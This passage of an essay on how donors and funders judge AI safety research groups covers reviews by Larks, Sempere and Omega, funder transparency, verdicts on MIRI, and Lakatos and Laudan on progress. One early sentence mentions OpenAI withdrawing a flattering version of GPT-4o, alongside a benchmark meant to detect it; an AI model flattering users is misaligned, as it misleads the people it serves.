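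A donor can learn something about a group from the tests it builds as well as from its scores. Roger thought that most of the difficulty and value in auditing research lay in making good test models. Marks estimated that Anthropic's first test model had taken 8 to 12 person-months, although he thought he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 person-months. A group that spends a year building test models may have no improved score to report.

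Donors can also check some of these tests against known failures. Suppose a group had released a benchmark for flattery before OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. If that version had scored well, the benchmark would have failed to detect flattery, and methods that improved scores on it would deserve little credit. This check works only for failures people have already noticed.

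## How published evaluations of safety groups have weighed the evidence

A donor has to turn all this evidence into one decision about a group, and few people have publicly explained how they do it. The most persistent was a forum user who writes as Larks and has a background in institutional investment. Each year from 2016 to 2021, he read what the main safety organisations had produced and compared it with their spending.

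### Larks's annual reviews

Larks compared his task to a securities analyst's. He summarised each group's main papers, gave his opinion of them, and listed its spending and reserves. He divided each group's cash and promised grants by its next annual budget to see how urgently it needed money. MIRI had about $30 million at the end of 2021 and planned to spend about $6 million the following year, so it could last about five years without another donation. Larks was sceptical of groups that asked for money to build up much more than 18 months of reserves.

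In 2021 Larks thought that many of the groups doing the best research were poor choices for a donor, because they were companies, already had enough money, or disclosed too little. He gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers. He published the decision in a simple cipher so that readers would reach their own conclusions first.

Larks read the papers and called a few of them excellent, but he did not score research quality numerically. When he judged relevance, he gave less credit to research that also made AI more capable, or that companies would do anyway to improve their products. This favoured MIRI, because he expected the makers of self-driving cars to meet some safety problems early and solve them, but not to do MIRI's mathematics.

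Larks could not always see a paper's relevance from the paper itself. A 2021 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda described a system that learns by imitating a teacher and asks for help when unsure. A forum post about it said the work was about mesa-optimisers, AI systems that pursue goals of their own as a side effect of training. The paper never used the term, and Larks suspected that academic reviewers were the reason. Someone reading only the paper could have judged its quality but would have struggled to see its purpose.

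Larks acknowledged that he had not generally checked the proofs and sometimes did not follow a step. He found papers written mainly in words easier to judge, though he thought technical ones were much more valuable. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley published far more than most groups, and he covered only the papers that interested him most. His comparison of output with budget is therefore least reliable for the most productive groups.

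Larks also said little about bad work. He thought many papers amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics", but he disliked conflict and mostly followed the field's habit of ignoring them. This habit worried him because he had sometimes learned only by chance that people he respected had a low opinion of work he admired. A reader who found a paper missing from his review couldn't tell whether he had rejected it or never seen it.

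In 2021 Larks added a simple form of expert opinion by asking each organisation which other one it would most like donors to fund. The Long-Term Future Fund won by a wide margin. He treated this as significant evidence, but warned that the question favoured well-known groups with many friends in the field.

Unpublished research was the hardest to judge. A group can take money from donors who fund secret work on trust and do nothing, but refusing to fund such work puts pressure on researchers to publish things that might be dangerous. Larks had given MIRI little credit for the private programme it began in 2017, so his opinion hardly changed when MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed. If it had succeeded, he would have undervalued MIRI. He accepted a similar risk of undervaluing new groups, which have no past output to judge. He thought people who knew the founders well should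 fund them at first, and that strangers should wait for a record, as most investors do with a new company.

### Why the reviews stopped

Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* in August 2022 that he would not write any more reviews, because they took a lot of time and he had acquired many conflicts of interest. In his last review, he had told readers to assume that he might have a conflict with any group in it, because he was not free to disclose them all.

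Larks also thought large funders had left small donors with little to decide. If the funders already supported a group, a small donation would mostly replace money they would have given anyway. If they had rejected it, a small donor who liked it was probably wrong. If they had never heard of it, Larks probably couldn't help. Nuño Sempere, who had evaluated other groups himself, replied that the reviews might now do the most good by changing the large funders' minds. The reply is strong because Larks's argument assumes that the funders usually choose well, and his reviews were one of the few public checks on whether they did. One of the two funders he named, the FTX Foundation, also disappeared within three months, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

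Some readers never used the reviews to choose a charity. One, replying to *Larks's shortform*, did not care about the donation question but relied on them to catch up on research and gave them to beginners as a reading list. A review can be useful in these ways even if its verdicts are wrong.

Alex Flint had already questioned whether anyone could get the verdicts right. In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, he praised Larks for reading the papers instead of counting them. But he thought the conclusions depended on recognising which research had "depth", meaning that it improved people's understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He thought it was extremely hard to tell, even years later, which work from 2012 or 2018 had done so. If he is right, evaluators can't rely on time alone to show whether their verdicts were correct.

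Flint also rejected part of Larks's theory of change. Larks believed that solving interesting problems would bring talented people into the field, who would then solve more of them. Flint feared that prestige would attract people with little interest in the problem, whose output would distract everyone else from deep work. A commenter thought the distraction was smaller than Flint feared, because a MIRI researcher had told her that he hardly read other people's work. The disagreement affects how an evaluator should score a popular paper, since Larks would give it extra credit for drawing people in, while Flint might count that against it.

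### Sempere's evaluations and his count of mistakes

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, tried to find out how far an evaluator could get with numbers. He looked at groups concerned with the long-term future and mostly left out those Larks covered, but his method could still apply to a technical safety group. He listed the questions someone would have to answer to estimate a group's impact, then separated the "principled case" for working on its problem from how well the group did the work. This separation is close to Soares's distinction between targets and progress.

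One of Sempere's cases was the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. ALLFED had published a model that gave about 95% confidence that an extra donation to its cause would do more good than one to AI safety. When he replaced the inputs he disagreed with, he got about 50%. He no longer trusted the 95% figure, but he thought the case for work in this area had survived a severe test.

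A published model let him examine ALLFED's target systematically, but he had no such model for its execution and could only report impressions of its research. As a non-expert, he was inclined to trust the group's own account, but some of his colleagues doubted the quality of its work. He concluded that independent experts should assess it.

Sempere's assessment of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was rougher. He skimmed its researchers' past work and put about 5 in a group whose priorities matched his own, 4 in an uncertain group, and 14 in a group he called unaligned or unproductive. Commenters said this was "almost unfairly subjective". The last label also combines two different faults, since a researcher can be productive on a topic Sempere thinks unimportant. Larks shared his impression that many of the centre's researchers were not focused on the long term,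 but called its 2021 paper on competition law and AI companies excellent. A donor who relied only on Sempere's count would have missed that paper.

Sempere published an estimate of his own past errors, which evaluators rarely do. In an earlier evaluation of 24 grants, he thought he had made 2 significant mistakes (about 8%) and about half a dozen minor ones. In another, of 10 prize-winning forum posts, he had made significant errors about at least 3 (30%). At those rates, a donor reading a review of ten safety groups should expect one to three serious mistakes without knowing where they were. Sempere did not produce a final ranking and advised readers not to base real decisions on the evaluations as they stood.

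### Omega's critiques of Redwood and Conjecture

In 2023, anonymous authors calling themselves Omega began publishing critiques of large safety groups. The two main authors were a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a person without a technical background. Omega chose groups that had more than $10 million a year in funding and had received little outside evaluation. The critiques compared each group's research with the best existing work and with academic standards of rigour. They also considered what staff had achieved before joining, as well as management and working conditions.

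Some groups said they were making risky bets, most of which would fail. Omega argued that $10 million was still enough to test several approaches, since it pays for about 33 years of one person's work at a generous $300,000 per year. If none had succeeded, in its view, the group had either grown too fast around an unproven idea or chosen several bad ones. Omega would still give credit for a failure that showed other researchers what to avoid.

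Their first subject was Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 that had received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy. One of its early projects used adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Redwood wanted a language model that would almost never continue a story with someone getting hurt. The attempt fell well short. Omega called this "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds or thousands of researchers had tried and failed for almost a decade to make image classifiers resist even barely visible changes to a picture.

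Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, objected that critics can tell this kind of story about any ambitious project after it fails. People had told him that several of his own most successful projects would not work. Omega answered that they did not object to the choice of problem, and changed the post to make this clear. They thought Redwood should have read more of the earlier research and found a new idea before starting. Steinhardt still disagreed, and thought the mistake was to pursue two ambitious goals at once, by letting attackers use any input and leaving people to decide what counted as an injury. He would have started with a simpler definition of failure. The dispute was therefore about how Redwood had pursued its target, although Omega's criticism had at first looked like a verdict on the target itself.

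Omega found that Redwood had produced several useful results but too few for the money. They thought Redwood's best published paper, which traced how a language model carries out a simple grammatical task, was no more impressive than two papers produced mainly by independent researchers or PhD students. They also calculated that Redwood had about 3.5 times CHAI's funding and did not think its output was 3.5 times as good.

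The ratio of Redwood's funding to CHAI's depends heavily on what is counted. About $6.6 million a year paid for Redwood's own work, and the rest ran a shared office called Constellation. CHAI received about $3 million a year, which makes the ratio 2.2. But Omega also estimated that only about half of CHAI's researchers worked on topics relevant to extinction, and halving CHAI's figure raises the ratio to 4.4. Larks had used spending instead of grants, and his figure for CHAI in 2021 was $1.25 million. Evaluators who count the money differently can therefore disagree about value for money even if they agree about every paper.

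Sempere thought the argument was missing steps, because other people's ability to do similar work cheaply does not show that Redwood could have done so. Omega replied by estimating that Redwood could have produced at least as much work, at the same quality, for $4 million to $8 million over two years. Omega thought Redwood had spent 25 to 30% of its money on expanding projects before it had a research agenda it was confident in, and that more senior researchers would have prevented some of its mistakes.

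Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, pointed out that about a third of the $20 million had gone to Constellation, and said that most of Redwood's expected value lay in futures where it would produce more research per dollar than it had so far. This is a reasonable position for a two-year-old organisation, but any group with a disappointing record could say the same, and a donor would have to wait years to check it. Redwood also considered its most significant work to be causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a network works. Omega had not chosen it as Redwood's best work. Omega agreed that it was more novel but was unsure how useful it would be in practice.

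Steinhardt also changed some Omega members' minds about Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's technical leader. Omega had counted his limited experience of machine learning research against Redwood. Steinhardt rated him as highly as a research scientist at a top university for machine learning, mainly for his strength with concepts. Omega had judged him by his public career history, while Steinhardt knew his work directly.

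The second critique, of Conjecture, a London company that had raised about $10 million from investors, was harsher. Omega thought that all of Conjecture's published research together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, because the hypotheses were unclear and Conjecture had chosen its evidence selectively. Omega found the company's newer target, AI systems that reason in humanlike steps, hard to assess because Conjecture kept many details secret. In an earlier review of its first year, Conjecture had decided that it spent too much effort making its work polished and readable, but Omega found many of the same posts difficult to understand.

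Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece". It said Omega had made factual errors, criticised strategies Conjecture had already abandoned, and relied on private conversations described too vaguely to answer. Omega made minor corrections but stood by their main claims. One reader thought Omega had used the wrong test in questioning Conjecture's standing as an expert adviser to governments. He argued that an adviser needs to understand the problem and the range of opinion about it, and that an organisation with a weak research record may still do so.

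*Against anonymous hit pieces* objected that people accused of poor research or bad character should know who is accusing them, and that anonymous attacks are easy to abuse. Omega believed signing the critiques would damage their careers. Their anonymity matters little for claims about published papers, because anyone can read the papers. It matters a good deal for claims from unnamed sources, because readers cannot tell whether the critics had something to gain. Larks's readers had a similar problem when he announced conflicts of interest that he could not describe.

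Omega estimated that the Redwood critique had taken at least 50 hours. A reader replying to *Omega's shortform* disagreed strongly with both critiques but wanted more people to examine safety organisations this way, and offered to comment on drafts. The public argument that followed the Redwood critique was at least as informative as its original verdict.

### How funders explain their choices

Large funders have far more influence than these reviewers, but outsiders can see less of their reasoning. Coefficient Giving relies on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison, so applicants have to guess how much each goal counts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, combines the opinions of many evaluators. Larks estimated that about 75% of what it gave in 2021 went to things he would have funded. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, though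 he and the fund's evaluators may have overlooked the same problems.

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that the field's grantmakers lacked the experience to choose well. He looked up the careers of the AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism, the movement most of these funders come from. A few had worked for ordinary charities, but not as grantmakers. He thought this mattered more in AI safety than in global health, where an inexperienced funder can learn from results.

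He had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness grants, in which every applicant could see the scoring rules. For example, a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to 3 for getting its clients health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to write down their criteria and weights in the same way, though they could still overrule the total if they explained why. Without written criteria, he argued, grantmakers may favour whatever appeals to them without noticing.

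He sent the article to the five funders before publishing it. By his account, several people replied with factual corrections, none of which changed his main point. He had a personal interest, since his own group depended on donors in this field and he complained that they had never told him what they expected for about $2 million. His evidence was also mostly about policy grants. A technical safety funder could copy the homelessness rules only in part, because it has nothing as easy to count as flats. It could award points for meeting milestones stated in advance, but awarding points for papers would have all the problems of counting papers. Still, written weights would let an applicant see whether a funder had rejected its target or its record.

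### Two verdicts on MIRI

Evaluators disagreed most clearly about MIRI in 2016. Open Philanthropy compared MIRI to an unsupervised graduate student. A researcher who knew Oxford's mathematics students called this comparison "bemusingly unfair". He thought it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of the most talented of those students, and he donated to MIRI for the first time.

Like Soares, he saw great value in stating a vague problem precisely, and he suspected that the reviewers had looked mainly at the solutions. He agreed more with Open Philanthropy about the target, since he was not convinced that MIRI's agenda was what AI safety needed. But no other agenda convinced him either, and he wanted researchers to pursue several. He also thought that MIRI was short of money, while most other technical safety work was short of people.

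He had been talking to MIRI's researchers for about three years. They had repeatedly failed to show him why decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. This made him more willing to believe that they understood things they could not yet explain. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, replied that new research often begins as an intuition that only a few colleagues share. Later, many people in the field find it interesting but disagree about its value, and she thought no AI safety research had yet got past that stage. If she is right, careful evaluators will often disagree, and a donor needs to know what each one gave credit for.

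| Evaluation | Targets | Progress | Output | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy on MIRI, 2016 | Little potential compared with other research | Relatively limited | Nontrivial but unimpressive | Specialists, for the three papers with published reviews |
| Larks, 2016–2021 | Favoured problems that others would not solve anyway | Not scored separately | The year's papers, set against the budget | Anyone with the papers and accounts, but not his conflicts of interest |
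| Sempere on ALLFED, 2021 | Fairly strong case, after changing the group's figures | Left to independent experts | Mixed second-hand impressions | Anyone, for the model, but not his colleagues' opinions |
| Omega on Redwood, 2023 | No objection to the choice of problem | Too little preparation before expanding | Useful, but too little for the money | Anyone, for papers and grants, but not private sources |
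| Omega on Conjecture, 2023 | New target too secret to assess properly | Few findings that changed their views | Below the standard of a workshop paper | Anyone, for published posts, but not private sources |

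## How evidence about targets and evidence about progress combine

Most of these evaluators judged a group's target and its progress separately, and few explained how one verdict should affect the other. A simple model helps here, though it is only an illustration with invented numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that a group reaches its target, $q$ the chance that reaching it helps, and $b$ the benefit if it does. The group's expected value is then

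$$V=p\times q\times b$$

Evidence about progress mostly affects $p$. Dewey's 10% was an estimate of $q$, because it was conditional on highly reliable agent design (HRAD) having already matured.

Suppose two groups have targets that would be equally beneficial. Group A has a 20% chance of reaching a target that is 10% likely to help, for a score of 0.020. Group B has an 80% chance of reaching a target that is 2% likely to help, for a score of 0.016. A donor should prefer A, but a modest error would reverse the ranking. If A's chance of reaching its target is actually 15%, its score falls to 0.015 and B ranks higher. B also ranks higher if its target is 3% likely to help, which raises its score to 0.024. Few evaluators could claim to tell 2% from 3%.

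Because the factors multiply, an error's effect on the score depends on its size relative to the estimate. B's 80% chance of reaching its target can be too low by at most a factor of 1.25, and even certain success would only tie B with A. B's 2% could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Say the donor reached 2% by averaging two equally likely possibilities, 0.5% and 3.5%, and could pay someone to find out which is right. At 3.5%, B scores 0.028 and the donor gains 0.008 by switching. At 0.5%, the donor stays with A. The investigation is therefore worth 0.004 on average, a fifth of A's score. Finding out whether B's chance of reaching its target is 70% or 90% would be worth nothing, because B would score 0.014 or 0.018, both below A's 0.02.

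The factor a donor knows least about is therefore usually the one most worth investigating, if anyone can learn more about it. That condition was hard to meet for HRAD, because Dewey did not know how to get much evidence about whether the research would apply to AI systems unlike those of 2017.

To answer Soares's two questions, an evaluator has to study the target first, but should not give it more weight for that reason, since in the model halving $p$ lowers the result as much as halving $q$.

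### What the model leaves out

The model gives no credit for partial results. If A also has a 40% chance of stopping at a partial result worth a tenth as much as the full one, counting that result raises A's score from 0.020 to 0.024. How much credit a partial result deserves depends on the target. A monitoring tool that catches half of an AI system's dangerous actions is useful, but a half-finished theory may not be.

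It also leaves out side benefits, such as the skills researchers gain on a mediocre project and later use in better work. These can be worth more than the project.

Good progress toward a dangerous target makes a group worse, because it makes the harm more likely. If reaching either target has a 0.5% chance of causing harm as large as the intended benefit, A's expected value falls by 0.001 and B's by 0.004, because B is four times as likely to reach its target.

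Finally, the model gives an average over many possible outcomes, and a donor sees only one of them. Even if every estimate is right, A has an 80% chance of missing its target. A donor who backed A and saw it fail therefore learns very little about whether the choice was a mistake.

### When progress is evidence about the target

So far $p$ and $q$ have been separate, but Soares argued in his reply to Wiblin that learning about one can change the other. He wrote that people who understood MIRI's approach and found it uncompelling often predicted that MIRI could not get some of the results it wanted. If MIRI then got those results, these critics would have been wrong about one of their reasons for rejecting the target. Soares said he would become more confident in MIRI's approach if MIRI found important pieces of the puzzle, especially ones that knowledgeable critics had predicted it would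 not find.

Bayes' rule shows how much confidence a donor should gain. Imagine a donor who is 30% confident that a target is good, meaning that reaching it would help. The donor thinks that a group would meet a certain milestone 50% of the time if the target is good and 30% of the time if it is bad. If the group meets it, the donor's credence should become

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{met})=\frac{0.30\times0.50}{0.30\times0.50+0.70\times0.30}\approx42\%$$

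This is a small increase, because able researchers often solve problems that turn out not to matter. Now imagine that the critics reject the target because they think its central ideas are confused and there is no solution to find. If they are right, the group might have only a 5% chance of meeting the milestone, so success is far more informative:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{met})=\frac{0.30\times0.50}{0.30\times0.50+0.70\times0.05}\approx81\%$$

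Missing the milestone would lower the credence to about 23% in the first case and 18% in the second.

Soares's claim is therefore correct only when the critics doubted that the group could get the result, since otherwise the increase is not large. The proof doesn't contradict a critic who says "you may well prove this, but it won't help anyone." If that is the critic's only doubt, they should think the milestone equally likely whether the target is good or bad, and should stay at 30%.

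Most sceptical donors have both doubts. The next table divides the 70% chance of a bad target equally between them:

| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of meeting the milestone | Credence after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is good | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| The target is bad because the result is out of reach | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| The target is bad because the result would not help | 35% | 50% | 51% |

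Success almost eliminates the doubt about whether the result is possible, but it raises the donor's confidence in the target only to 44%. The doubt about whether the result would be useful grows, because success is just as likely when the target is not useful as when it is good. Further successes of the same kind could never raise the donor's confidence above about 46%.

A donor can use the 5% figure only if the critics made that prediction. Soares did not name the critics or say which results they thought were impossible. A group that wants credit for surprising people should ask its critics for their probabilities before it starts, and publish them.

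### Applying the condition to Dewey's doubts

Dewey mostly doubted that HRAD would be useful, and did not claim that MIRI's problems were unsolvable. He had heard about logical induction before he wrote his assessment, but still gave HRAD only about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI.

He took HRAD's lack of strong advocates among AI researchers as a sign that it was less likely to be good basic science and less likely to apply to systems like today's. An impressive theorem can resolve the first worry without affecting the second. This is roughly what happened before the 2017 grant, when Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical despite praise for logical induction.

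Dewey also thought it possible, though unlikely, that his preferred alternative, learning to reason from humans, would need some parts of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, to be reliable. Failures in real systems might settle that question, but more theorems would not. If AI developers badly needed HRAD's kind of understanding, he expected some early systems would probably fail in ways that revealed the need. He admitted that other failures might appear only in very capable systems, when it would be too late to learn from them.

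A donor who shares Dewey's 25% credence that HRAD applies to advanced AI can compare two possible milestones. In the first, MIRI solves another problem on Soares's list. If that has a 50% chance of happening when HRAD applies and a 45% chance when it doesn't, success raises the donor's credence to only 27%. In the second, someone uses an HRAD theory to predict a previously unnoticed failure in a working neural network. If the corresponding chances are 30% and 3%, success raises the credence to about 77%.

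MIRI could fairly have objected that its theories were too young for the second test. If so, failing the test would have been weak evidence against the theories, but passing it would still have answered Dewey's main doubt.

### Lakatos and programmes that drift

Philosophers of science have long asked how to judge a line of research before anyone knows whether it is right. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought people should judge a whole research programme, a series of theories that share core claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that he called a programme progressive if its new theories predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. A degenerating programme predicts nothing new, or predicts wrongly and explains the failures afterwards.

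Lakatos gave Edmond Halley's prediction of a comet's return as an example of progress, because nobody could have made it so exactly without Newton's theory. He gave no credit for predictions that rival programmes also made. A similar condition applies to Soares's claim, since a success is strong evidence only if it would be unlikely on the critics' view.

Lakatos did not want scientists to abandon a programme as soon as a prediction failed. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos 1969) describes Karl Popper's view that honest thinkers state exactly what would make them give up their position. Soares's promise to change course if MIRI made no concrete progress fits this view. Lakatos replied that a failed test shows some assumption is wrong without showing which one. If radio astronomers' measurements contradict a theory of gravity, the fault may be in the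 theory of how radio telescopes work. MIRI's leaders had the same difficulty when they could not explain why their 2017 programme failed.

Lakatos also observed that Mercury's orbit had conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, but that scientists rejected the theory only when Einstein offered a better one. Similarly, a donor can compare a struggling group with others that have worked on the same problem, since slow progress may mean only that the problem is hard.

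MIRI's mathematics did not predict observations, so a donor could not have counted its successful predictions. Lakatos faced the same obstacle when he criticised Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. Carnap's attempts raised technical problems, and his solutions raised more of them, until he was writing about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift, in which researchers, in the extreme case, solve only problems they created themselves while working on the original one. He did not deny that Carnap was a careful and precise thinker, so reviewers who checked each paper separately could have approved every one without noticing that the work had moved away from the original problem.

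This kind of drift is the most useful of Lakatos's ideas for AI safety, because an evaluator can look for it without waiting for a final outcome. The evaluator starts from the group's current problem, traces how it arose from the original one, and asks whether solving it would still help. Logical induction does fairly well on this test, because statisticians had wanted some of its main properties long before MIRI existed. Google DeepMind's 2024 effort to improve its sparse autoencoder scores arguably did worse. Lakatos did allow a programme to end up with a different problem if the new one was more important, but deciding whether it is requires another judgement about targets.

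Lakatos's approach is hard to use for deciding when to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* points out that he never said how to measure degeneration or how much of it is fatal. His judgements could also be badly wrong. In 1974 a paper by Urbach, written with Lakatos's active help, concluded that the research programme that attributed group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity could not explain. The environmental programme then took the lead, but a safety group may not have that long to recover from a similar misjudgement.

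Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend turned this into a dilemma. If funders stop paying for programmes judged to be degenerating, they will end some that would have recovered, but if nobody acts on the judgement, it makes little difference to science. Lakatos answered that he was only appraising programmes, not advising anyone how to act. A donor cannot give that answer, because the money has to go somewhere. The best compromise is probably to give a doubtful programme less money, but enough to find out whether it is recovering, which is close to what Dewey recommended for HRAD.

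### Laudan and work that is worth pursuing

Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, defended unproven work differently, by separating accepting a theory from pursuing it (Laudan 1981, in *The Philosophy of Progress*). He thought sixteenth-century astronomers had good reason to work on Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, but not yet enough evidence to accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his rule was to accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving them fastest. By this rule, if an old tradition has solved 40 problems but only one in the past five years, and a new one has solved four in that time, scientists should still accept the old tradition but pursue the new one.

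His distinction applies well to AI safety. A donor who thinks a target will probably prove useless can still pay people to investigate it. Dewey took this view of HRAD and favoured funding it, though not because it was solving problems unusually fast.

A high rate of progress is a less reliable reason to fund safety research. Critics have asked whether explaining the motion of the planets counts as one problem or eight, and the same ambiguity affects Soares's count of "two, maybe three" problems out of five. Laudan acknowledged that his theory still needed a clear way to tell problems apart and weigh their importance. Von Eckardt also criticised Laudan's rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), focusing on whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. In AI safety, the rule would favour anyone whose problems are small and quick to solve. The speed of the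 automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested does not show that their ten alignment failures matter more than MIRI's five problems.

Laudan also argued that a goal is irrational if people do not know how to achieve it, would not know if they had achieved it, and could not even tell whether they were getting closer. He was objecting to the idea that science aims at true theories, and proposed that it aim to solve problems instead. A safety group does something similar when it replaces "prevent a catastrophe" with a research target it would recognise on reaching. But Laudan could drop truth as the aim of science and count each solved problem as progress in its own right. A safety group's donors are paying for lower risk, so a solved problem is worth little to them unless it helps lower that risk.

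Lakatos noticed a related gap in Popper's philosophy. A theory can survive every test so far and still be false, so Popper needed to assume that surviving tests is a sign of being close to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos's own account needs the same kind of assumption. In AI safety, the theory of change serves as that assumption. The donor's confidence in it is $q$, and neither Lakatos nor Laudan offers a way to estimate $q$ from progress alone.

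### How the weights depend on the decision

A donor choosing between fields, such as interpretability and agent foundations, should give most weight to evidence about targets. Fields might differ by a factor of ten or more in how likely their results are to help and in how large the benefit would be, while competent groups' chances of reaching their targets might differ by a factor of two or three. One group's excellent year should barely affect this choice. The donor would learn more from checking whether a whole field has drifted from its original problem and comparing forecasts of what advanced AI will be like.

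For a donor choosing between groups with the same target, $q$ and $b$ are the same for both and cancel out:

$$\frac{V_X}{V_Y}=\frac{p_X\,q\,b}{p_Y\,q\,b}=\frac{p_X}{p_Y}$$

When two organisations have the same target, progress is almost all that matters, and comparisons of citations or benchmark scores are most useful. The donor should still check that the targets are the same. Two groups may both say they are building a lie detector for language models when only one is trying to make it work on questions that people cannot answer.

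The donor also has to ask what the money would change. A donation might raise Group X's chance of success from 60% to 61%, while the same donation to Group Y would raise its chance from 20% to 25%. X has made more progress, but the donation would do five times as much good at Y.

A job applicant cannot spread risk across ten groups as a donor can. The applicant should therefore give extra weight to whatever will still be valuable if the target proves mistaken, such as good supervision and skills that other employers want. Applicants also have better access to information than most donors. In an interview, they can ask which approach the group last abandoned and why, and what result would make it give up its present target. The people answering found the case convincing enough to stay, so it is worth asking a former employee too.

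Managers judging their staff should give less weight to results than donors do, because one person's results depend so much on luck. Suppose a strong researcher has a 20% chance of success on each year's project and a weaker one has a 10% chance. The strong researcher has about a 33% chance of having no successes in five years ($0.8^5$), and the weaker one has about a 59% chance ($0.9^5$). A manager who was initially 50% confident that someone was strong should still be about 36% confident after five failures. Five failures are therefore too little evidence to dismiss someone, and doing so would teach the rest of the staff to choose easy projects.

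Managers can look at decisions that donors never see. They can check whether a researcher tackled the riskiest step early, noticed when an approach was failing, and left a record that a colleague could use. If the manager assigned the target, the researcher should not be blamed if it proves irrelevant. But a researcher who warned that the problem had drifted deserves credit, even if the warning delayed a paper.
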